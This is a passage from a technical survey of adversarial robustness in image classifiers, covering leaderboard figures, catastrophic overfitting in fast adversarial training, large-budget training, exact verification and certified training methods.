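| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural differential equation | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four additions seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Under an adaptive attack, each scored below its original network. The original networks did not all face equally varied attacks, so the additions may not have made them worse. But there is no longer any evidence of an improvement.

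Papers can continue to cite superseded figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 RobustBench models, still names the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

### The best figures in 2026

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It is a large convolutional network from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. Attacks change the network's answer on about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, compared with about half for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

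Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher 74.97% at the same budget, and 95.76% on unaltered images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They tested with AutoAttack but not with an adaptive attack. Their model is a standard vision transformer with no added defensive component, so there is less reason to expect a large correction than there was for MeanSparse.

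On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, *MeanSparse* reports 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.56% for the network it modified. Given the corrections on CIFAR, the lower figure is safer to rely on. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports about 71% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a very large vision transformer trained on a web collection of more than a billion images.

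These models still lose ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the 186 models, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related one. The ImageNet comparison needed no substitutes.

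### What raised the figures

More training data made the biggest difference. RobustBench lists two versions of the same network from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The version trained only on CIFAR-10 reaches 57.14%, and the version trained with extra images reaches 65.87%. With extra images, this network scored 3.1 points higher than a much smaller one.

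Later work replaced the extra photographs with images from diffusion models, which generate new pictures resembling their training data. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and training time fixed. Raising the share from zero to 90% increased robust accuracy under a 40-step projected gradient attack from 56.9% to 73.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 77.2% to 94.4%. The 40-step attack is evidently weaker than AutoAttack, since the same architecture scored only 71.3% under AutoAttack after twice as much training.

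Larger models and longer training helped too. From that 71.3%, Wu and colleagues gained 0.9 points by using a larger transformer and 1.2 points by training the original one three times as long. With five times the original number of passes through the data, the larger model reached 74.97%. Architecture also matters, not just size. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that redesigned blocks, with a rule for scaling depth and width together, consistently outperformed standard wide networks.

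Smooth activations matter here because Sinha and colleagues' proof requires them. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues replaced the ReLU activations of a 50-layer ImageNet network with a smooth alternative. Accuracy under a projected gradient attack rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and ordinary accuracy rose by 0.9 points. They argue that the abrupt change in ReLU's slope produces poor gradients, both for finding alterations and for updating the weights.

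This gain suggests that smooth activations make the inner search work better in practice, well outside the range of the proof. It does not mean that the guarantee applied to the network. A smooth activation makes the constant $L$ finite, but $L$ can still be enormous, as it may have been for the ELU digit classifiers with bounds near two million. Leaderboard rankings do not show how much smoothness contributes to the current records, because the entries also differ in data, size and training time.

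### How much survival proves

Surviving an attack shows only that this particular search found no damaging alteration. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find such an alteration if one existed, and nobody can calculate that probability for a deep network.

Agreement between different attacks is some evidence that they haven't missed many failures. In 2020, the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%. Counting every image on which any of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeded lowered accuracy only to 44.04%, so the attacks were mostly finding the same failures. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the lowest known accuracy for this model under attack.

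Other networks without special components have been just as stable. A newer attack lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set. For models of this kind, then, AutoAttack succeeds on nearly every image that the other published attacks succeed on.

This may be because few damaging alterations remain, or because all the attacks miss the same ones. The second explanation is plausible because every method in AutoAttack improves an alteration step by step, either following the gradient or keeping random changes that help. All of them would miss a narrow peak surrounded by flat ground, like the bump in the counting argument above. Researchers also have little incentive to keep attacking an old model that ranks near the bottom of a leaderboard.

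The second explanation matters less to someone worried about attackers with today's tools, since alterations that no known method can find are not an immediate threat. But it means that 44.04% can't be taken as the model's true worst-case accuracy, which could be much lower. The figure also applies to only one norm and one budget. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model drops sharply soon after the budget passes the 0.3 used in training.

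### Planted examples

Jung and Szyller proposed a different kind of test, based on an idea from privacy research. They plant "canaries", real images with deliberately wrong labels, in the training data and study how the trained model handles them.

First, they train a reference model on the original data. For each training image they compute the margin $m(x)$, the score of the correct label minus that of the runner-up, and estimate how small an attack could make it:

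$$s(x) = m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the second term is the most the margin could drop if the slope were constant. They take the 1% of images with the lowest values, replace each correct label with the runner-up, and train a new model from scratch. If the new model has learned the false label of one of these images, called canaries, they search for a permitted alteration to the image that makes the model predict the correct label.

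With projected gradient training on CIFAR-10, the model learned the false labels of 337 out of 500 canaries. A 20-step search within 8/255 restored the true label for 307 of these, or 91.1%, while the ordinary attack success rate on the same model was 36.8%. MART and TRADES, two variants of adversarial training, had recovery rates of 88.6% and 64.3%, although their ordinary attack success rates were close to 36.8%. For projected gradient training, half the search budget, 4/255, was enough to restore the true label for 61% of the learned canaries.

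Jung and Szyller also applied the test to two methods that provide certificates. The certified distances were much smaller around canaries than around ordinary images. For a method that adds random noise, the average was 0.061 around canaries and 0.449 around ordinary images. No search restored a true label inside a certified distance, as expected if the certificates are valid.

The 91.1% and 36.8% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. An ordinary attack pushes a correctly classified image toward a wrong label. The canary search pushes a mislabelled image back to the label that fits its content, which the model has learned from thousands of correctly labelled images of the same class. A cat labelled "dog" should be easy to turn back into "cat", and an ideal classifier would have called it a cat from the start. A high recovery rate therefore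 does not mean that the model's 51% robust accuracy is overstated.

A control within the paper supports this reading. When Jung and Szyller chose the images at random but kept the runner-up labels, the model learned only 67 of the 500 false labels, and the search restored 57 of those, or 85%. Most of the high recovery rate seems to come from the false labels, and choosing vulnerable images adds about 6 points. The rates are also noisy. Recovery was 91% with 1% canaries, 76% with 2%, 80% with 3% and 87% with 5%, and all the experiments used a single random seed.

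The audit does not measure what an attack misses, either. That would require planting examples known to have a damaging alteration and counting how often the search fails to find one. Nobody knows in advance whether any permitted alteration restores the true label of one of Jung and Szyller's canaries, so a failed search may mean that the canary is robust or that the search is poor. The test also requires retraining with the false labels included, so it examines a similar model rather than the one in use. Its most useful result may be the difference between TRADES and the other two methods. Ordinary attack rates hardly show this difference, but confirming it would require repeated training runs.

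## Experiments with larger perturbations: where the training breaks down

Most published robustness figures use one standard perturbation budget for each dataset, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. When researchers raise the budget, adversarial training eventually stops working. The inner search may miss the perturbations that cause errors, or the parameter updates may fail to reach a robust model even though one exists. The budget may also be so large that a perturbed image no longer fits its original label, in which case neither a better search nor better optimisation helps.

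### The collapse of one-step training

Projected gradient training is slow because every step of the search requires another pass through the network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried a single fast gradient step instead. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step projected gradient searches from ten random starting points.

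| Search used in training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two models at 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under repeated-step attacks then dropped suddenly, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this drop catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the first run before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%.

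In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how the collapse depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, one-step training worked up to 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one. At 10/255, accuracy under attack was 0% either way. More search steps move the breakdown to larger budgets. At 16/255, ten-step training reached 33.2%, while two-step training averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 14 points because only some runs avoided collapse.

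The length of training matters too. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delays the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th, but does not prevent it. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start lowered accuracy under attack from 20.6% to 0.1%, though they did not repeat these runs.

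### Why a single step stops working

A single step finds the worst alteration if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. When the gradient changes, the loss after an alteration $\delta$ is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \langle \nabla \ell(x), \delta\rangle + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The one-step method uses only the first two terms. Doubling the budget doubles the predicted rise in loss but quadruples the last term, so the prediction gets worse as the alterations grow. ReLU networks have kinks where $H$ does not exist, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that their prediction error also grows with the length of the alteration.

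Much of the benefit of a random start comes from shortening the alteration. Cutting it back to the permitted region makes it, on average, about as long as a change of 7/255 to every value. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion took a step of 7/255 without a random start, accuracy under attack was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start, both with early stopping.

Gradient alignment measures local linearity. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it, so it is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a run at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the data. Accuracy under repeated-step attacks fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

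Suppose the loss along the step direction is 0.5 at the original image, 3.0 halfway to the edge of the budget, and 0.1 at the edge. The one-step search jumps to the edge and returns an image that the model already classifies well, so training never uses the damaging image halfway along. Training can therefore lower its measured loss by curving the loss surface like this, without making the model robust. Once this has happened on most images, the procedure is close to ordinary training.

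The altered image may even help the model, because the search computes the alteration from the correct label and can leave a pattern that reveals that label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as related to backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to respond to a trigger pattern. This would fit the sharp rise in accuracy under the one-step attack.

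The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at 10/255 with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deeper networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

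### Detecting and preventing the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a model every 100 batches during one-step adversarial training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, so it was no use as a warning.

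Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to prevent this drift. But the training loss covers only the alterations that the one-step search finds. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the loss under a repeated-step attack grew about tenfold while the one-step loss fell. The collapse is therefore mainly a failure of the inner search, since an accurate search would have exposed the problem.

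To remedy collapse, Pan adds a reset to a one-step method that keeps the model's outputs on original and altered images close together. The reset returns the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 50.49% of multi-step training with averaged weights. In one run, waiting for a 10-point drop instead of an 8-point drop lowered the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. All the tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

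Other remedies surveyed in *SORA* (2026) add noise or adapt the step length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign instead penalises low gradient alignment directly. At 16/255, it raised the accuracy of one-step training under a projected gradient attack from 0% to 28.9%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.6%, about 8 points lower, compared with a gap of 3 points at 8/255. Accuracy under a projected gradient attack may therefore overstate robustness more at larger perturbations.

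GradAlign kept the search from collapsing even at a budget of 32/255, but the resulting model was not accurate enough to be useful. It classified only 23% of unaltered images correctly and 13% under attack, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

### When training misses a robust model that exists

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) ran multi-step adversarial training on MNIST at increasing perturbation budgets $\epsilon$. Training from random weights did not reduce the loss much when $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.35. They then trained a model already trained at 0.3 for five more passes through the data at 0.4. In another run, they raised the budget by 0.01 after each pass.

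| MNIST training budget | Unaltered | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradually from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

These results show that weights with a much lower training loss at 0.4 existed, and that training from random weights had failed to find them. Starting from an ordinary, non-robust model did not help.

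The same approach had more limited success on CIFAR-10:

| CIFAR-10 training budget | Unaltered | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The model trained at 32/255 was less robust to perturbations of 16/255 than the model trained at 16/255, and it lost most of its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Gradually raising the perturbation size during training also failed on CIFAR-10 under several schedules.

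Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, examined why large budgets make the outer training harder. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the parameters, computed at the exact worst-case alterations. For any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the parameters, they prove that

$$\|g(\theta) - g(\theta')\| \;\le\; A\,\|\theta-\theta'\| + 2B\epsilon.$$

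Here $A$ bounds how fast the gradient on a fixed input changes with the parameters, and $B$ bounds how fast it changes with the input. The second term remains even when the two sets of parameters are almost identical, because the worst alteration can jump from one side of the permitted region to the other. The largest possible jump grows with $\epsilon$. In the regime where Sinha and colleagues prove their guarantees, the worst alteration moves smoothly instead of jumping.

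Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. With larger perturbation budgets, gradients were smaller during the first 2,000 batches and the weights stayed closer to their random starting values. During the last 2,000 batches, the gradients were larger and did not decay. The final loss surface was more sharply curved. In some small networks, all the ReLU units in one layer output zero for every training image, so the model gave the same answer to every input and could no longer learn.

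A constant answer does not always mean that optimisation has failed. Liu and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, a constant classifier minimises the robust loss once the budget is large enough. For logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$, the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the two labels are equally common, giving one pixel a small weight reduces the average loss only if half the difference between the two classes' average values at that pixel exceeds $\epsilon$. If the class averages differ by at most 0.6 at any pixel, the best weights at $\epsilon=0.3$ are therefore all zero. Better optimisation would only reach this useless solution faster.

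For deep networks, Liu and colleagues start with a small budget and increase it linearly or along a cosine curve. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.4$, the linear schedule reduced the error from 10.9% to 8.8% under a 100-step attack and from 19.6% to 17.1% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The schedule also worked over a wider range of learning rates. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) later used a simpler version, training at $\epsilon/2$ before moving to larger budgets.

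In these experiments, training at a constant 0.4 succeeded from random weights, although Shaeiri and colleagues could not get it to work above 0.35 even after trying other architectures, optimisers and learning rates. The 0.35 limit therefore depends on the training setup. On Liu and colleagues' constant-budget models, Square Attack found almost twice as many errors as the 100-step attack. This is a reason to treat Shaeiri and colleagues' 90% as an upper estimate, since it comes from projected gradient attacks alone. They also ran gradient-free attacks as a check and reported that their MNIST models passed.

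### A budget with a known limit

At $\epsilon=0.5$ on MNIST, an adversary can turn every image the same grey, so the highest possible robust accuracy is about 11%, achieved by always predicting the most common digit. Yet when Shaeiri and colleagues extended training from $\epsilon=0.3$ to $\epsilon=0.5$, the model scored 80% against the attack used in training.

A search with 1,000 shorter steps lowered this to 30%. Using the gradient itself instead of only its signs lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The first measurement was about 70 points too high because the model had learned to make its own training search fail, much like the one-step models. The stronger attacks did not noticeably lower accuracy for the model trained at 0.4. This makes a similar failure less likely for that model, but nobody knows the highest possible accuracy at 0.4.

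### Alterations that change the correct label

Sinha and colleagues objected to large ∞-norm budgets because they can make images unreadable. An altered image can also be a readable picture of a different digit. Adversarial training still keeps the original label, so it trains the model to give a wrong answer.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such alterations on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest match among slightly shifted and rotated images of other digits, then used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also edited images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of labels agreed on the same new digit.

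| Budget | Changed label, automated | Changed label, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.4, a person can turn most digits into other digits. Shaeiri and colleagues report 90% robust accuracy at this budget, but they count the original label as correct in every case. Some of that apparent success would come from the model keeping the original label despite changes that people can plainly see.

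Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They trained models at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people's labels on the label-changing images. On the successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a projected gradient model trained at 0.3 never did. Both figures come from only about 20 images. Letting the training adversary also shift and rotate images improved agreement, but models trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

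The problem also appears on colour photographs. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 frog that partly resembles a deer after an alteration of 16/255. They report that many alterations of 32/255 change the label people would give. Low-contrast images change at a smaller $\epsilon$ than high-contrast ones, so no single $\epsilon$ suits every image.

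They compared training at 8/255 and 16/255. The last column uses a 100-step gradient attack.

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| Projected gradient, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to conflicting labels. This is plausible for projected gradient training, which lost 16 points on unaltered images and gained 11 under the larger attack. But it cannot fully explain the TRADES result, because training at 16/255 made TRADES worse even against attacks of that size, where the test uses the same original labels as the training, so some other part of the training must also have gone wrong.

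Their own method raises the perturbation budget gradually and changes the training for perturbations above 12/255. In half of the updates, the search for a perturbation penalizes visible differences, so that the altered image should keep its label. In the other half, the training target mixes the model's predictions for the original image and for a strongly altered version, which lets the model become less certain of the original label as the image starts to look like something else.

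An ablation helps separate the effect of these changes from the rest of the method. It uses a budget of 16/255 and compares against AWP, which also perturbs the model's weights during training.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | 71.63% | 15.92% |
| New method without the special treatment of large alterations | 77.16% | 24.93% |
| Full new method | 80.24% | 22.73% |

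Most of the improvement came from changes, including the gradual budget, that preceded the special treatment, so better optimisation seems to have mattered more than resolving the label conflict. The special treatment raised accuracy by 3 points on unaltered images and lowered it by 2 under attack. The drop is hard to interpret because the attack test counts the original label as correct even if the image now resembles another class.

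### Why guarantees have the same limit

A robustness certificate also assumes that the original label $y$ stays correct. Sinha and colleagues build this into the transport cost by making any change of label infinitely expensive. Suppose that people would give an altered image $x'$ a different label $y'$, and that a certificate for this image limits the loss for the original label to $a$. The model then assigns the original label a probability of at least $e^{-a}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-a}$ for the new one. Its loss on the label people would choose is therefore

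$$\ell(\theta; x', y') \;\ge\; -\ln(1-e^{-a}).$$

For $a=0.1$ this is at least 2.35, about the same as for random guessing among ten digits. A tighter certificate makes it larger. For such an image, the proof guarantees that the model is wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues showed this on a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set for every alteration up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label. On their 100 automated alterations, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, they matched 12% of the time.

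MNIST allows this kind of certificate because its images are almost entirely black and white. A classifier could round every pixel to black or white before choosing a label. No change below 0.5 per pixel would then affect its answer on a purely black-and-white image. But a person can clearly see a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which the classifier would round to black.

A better distance measure could in principle solve the problem by assigning a larger distance to every change that alters an image's label than to any harmless change. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour rule using it would label every image correctly.

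For the MNIST networks of Sinha and colleagues, useful certificates cover such small distances that no digit could change into another. Digits could change if better bounds extended the guarantee to larger budgets, and this would happen at a smaller budget if it were an average over images rather than a limit on each image. Suppose turning one digit into another requires a squared distance of 36. An average budget of 1.96, the squared distance from changing every pixel by 0.05, would let the adversary convert about 5% of the images by leaving the rest unchanged, whereas a limit of 1.96 on each image would allow no conversions.

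## Verification: comparing proved and measured robustness

When an attack fails on an image, either no permitted alteration changes the label or the search missed one. A complete verifier determines which is true for one image and one trained network, either by returning an alteration that changes the label or by proving that none exists. It works regardless of the training method, so it can directly test whether adversarial training without a guarantee produced real robustness. The problem is NP-hard, which in practice limits exact answers to small networks.

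### Exact smallest alterations

Several defences described earlier scored well because their training made gradient searches miss damaging alterations that still existed. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, checked whether projected gradient training does the same. They trained two small MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, one with projected gradient training and one without. The architecture has 24 hidden units per layer and about 20,000 weights, and reaches 97% accuracy with ordinary training.

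For ten test images, they looked for the smallest ∞-norm change that would make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, or 90 cases per network. A strong gradient attack first found a change that worked. The verifier Reluplex then checked whether a smaller one existed, and a binary search narrowed the smallest distance to within 0.001.

Reluplex finished 38 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, with 35 cases in common. Over those 35, the average smallest alteration was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, a 4.2-fold increase. No future attack can reduce these distances by more than the search's tolerance. The gradient attack had found averages of 0.042 and 0.18, and Reluplex improved on it by 12% for the ordinary network and 11% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had therefore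 not made the attack noticeably less reliable.

The 35 cases are the ones the verifier could finish on both networks, so they may not be typical. But the published averages allow a cautious comparison across all 90. On the ordinary network, the smallest alterations found average 0.061, so the true minimum distances average at most that. On the adversarially trained network, the minimum distances in the 81 finished cases average 0.193. Even if the other nine were zero, the average would be 0.174, about 2.8 times the ordinary network's 0.061.

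In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network could be fooled by a smaller alteration than the ordinary network could, 12.8% smaller on average. In some cases, the smallest alteration that fooled the network was also 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. In the most extreme of these, the gradient at first led away from the nearest such alteration, and starting the attack from random points did not help much. The experiment used only ten images and one pair of networks, too few to show how common such cases are.

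### Exact error rates

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, extended exact verification to the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images. Their method rewrites the network as a set of linear constraints plus some yes-or-no choices. Suppose that, for all permitted alterations of an image, the input $x$ of a ReLU unit $y = \max(0, x)$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$ the unit always passes its input through, and if $u \le 0$ it always outputs zero. In both cases it is linear and easy to handle. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the program adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

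$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = x$, and $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Once every choice is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard solver can quickly search for a damaging alteration. There are up to $2^k$ combinations for $k$ unstable units, but the solver can usually rule out many at once. The running time therefore depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network.

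The table shows error rates for three networks under ∞-norm changes of up to 0.1.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | True error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 units | Projected gradient | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| Convolutional, 4,804 units | Projected gradient | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | 136 s |
| Convolutional, 4,804 units | Upper bound on the loss | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |

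The first row is the most direct evidence that heuristic adversarial training works. The verifier resolved every test image, and the true error was only 0.71 points above the error under attack. The ordinary digit classifier of Sinha and colleagues misclassified every image at this budget, though it had a different architecture. For the larger network in the second row, the solver ran out of time on about 3% of the images. Even if all of them were vulnerable, the error would be 7.21%.

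This evidence covers small networks, a simple dataset and a modest budget. Tjeng and colleagues also trained the first network with a budget of 0.15, larger than the one they tested. For both adversarially trained networks, they added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Such a penalty pushes many weights to zero, which tends to make verification easier, so these two networks may be easier to verify than most adversarially trained networks.

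The two convolutional networks have the same architecture and almost the same error under attack, but verification took 39 times as long for the one trained on attacks. That network averaged 546 unstable units per image, compared with 121 for the one trained on an upper bound. Reluplex finished more cases on Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network than on their ordinarily trained one, so adversarial training does not always make a network harder to verify than ordinary training does.

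### Training with interval bounds

The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method from the background section. A small example shows why it is loose. Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and let each change by up to 0.1. The first layer has two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2).$$

Before the ReLU, each unit's range is centered on its value at the original image, which is 1.0 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$. The range extends in each direction by the sum of the unit's absolute weights times 0.1. This is 0.2 for both units, so the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and −0.2 to 0.2. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives 0.8 to 1.2 for $h_1$ and 0 to 0.2 for $h_2$.

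Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the only other label's score by $h_1 - 4.5\,h_2$. The lowest value the ranges allow is $0.8 - 4.5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, so the interval method cannot certify the image. But the true minimum is 0.1, at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, so the image is safe. The method combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires both pixels to be dark, with the highest $h_2$, which requires the first pixel to be bright, and no image satisfies both conditions. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow at every layer.

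A complete verifier settles the example by splitting it into two cases. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and the lead is at least 0.8. If $x_1 > x_2$, the lead equals $5.5x_2 - 3.5x_1$, whose minimum over the permitted range is 0.1. This strategy, called branch and bound, splits unstable units one at a time until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out.

Interval bound training calculates the loss from the pessimistic leads. In the example, the bound on the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{0.1}) \approx 0.74$, compared with a true worst case of $\ln(1 + e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.64$. Minimising the bound favours weights that keep the ranges narrow, which makes the network easy to certify but restricts what it can learn. To keep training stable, the original version also needed hundreds of passes through the data, during which the budget slowly rose to its final value.

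Networks trained on tighter bounds usually do worse. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an interval bound overestimates it, so the best current methods train on something in between. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average:

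$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{bound}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is pure interval training. Another method, SABR, keeps the ranges narrower by computing interval bounds only for a small box around an alteration that the attack found.

Neither mixture is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running a complete verifier on the trained network. These methods use heuristic training to produce a network that a verifier can check, giving up the guarantee during training to get higher accuracy.

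The best weight on the bound depends on the perturbation budget. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses $\alpha = 0.004$ at 2/255 and $\alpha = 0.5$ at 8/255. Even at a weight of 0.004, the bound can still have a real influence, because a loose bound can give a much larger loss than an attack. Melis and colleagues varied the weight in their own method and found that lowering it from a high value at first improved both ordinary and certified accuracy. Below a certain point, certified accuracy fell sharply while accuracy under attack kept rising.

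Two recent methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture already put through projected gradient training. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to produce internal features like the teacher's. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by a point, but certified accuracy did not clearly change.

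AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the network to give an altered image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. They argue that these probabilities are a smoother target than the correct label alone. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however far the correct label's logit rises above the others. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to the correct label and 0.1 to the only other label, the loss is lowest when their logits differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and a larger gap increases it.

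Some of the apparent progress in certified training comes from better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran 300 automated tuning trials per method on each benchmark and compared the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the mixed methods did best. At 8/255, all the methods gave broadly similar results, and plain interval training was among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered most. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

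They also found that researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the results were worse in every comparison. The certificate for each test image remains valid, but the published percentages probably overstate the share of new images a verifier could certify.

### Randomised smoothing

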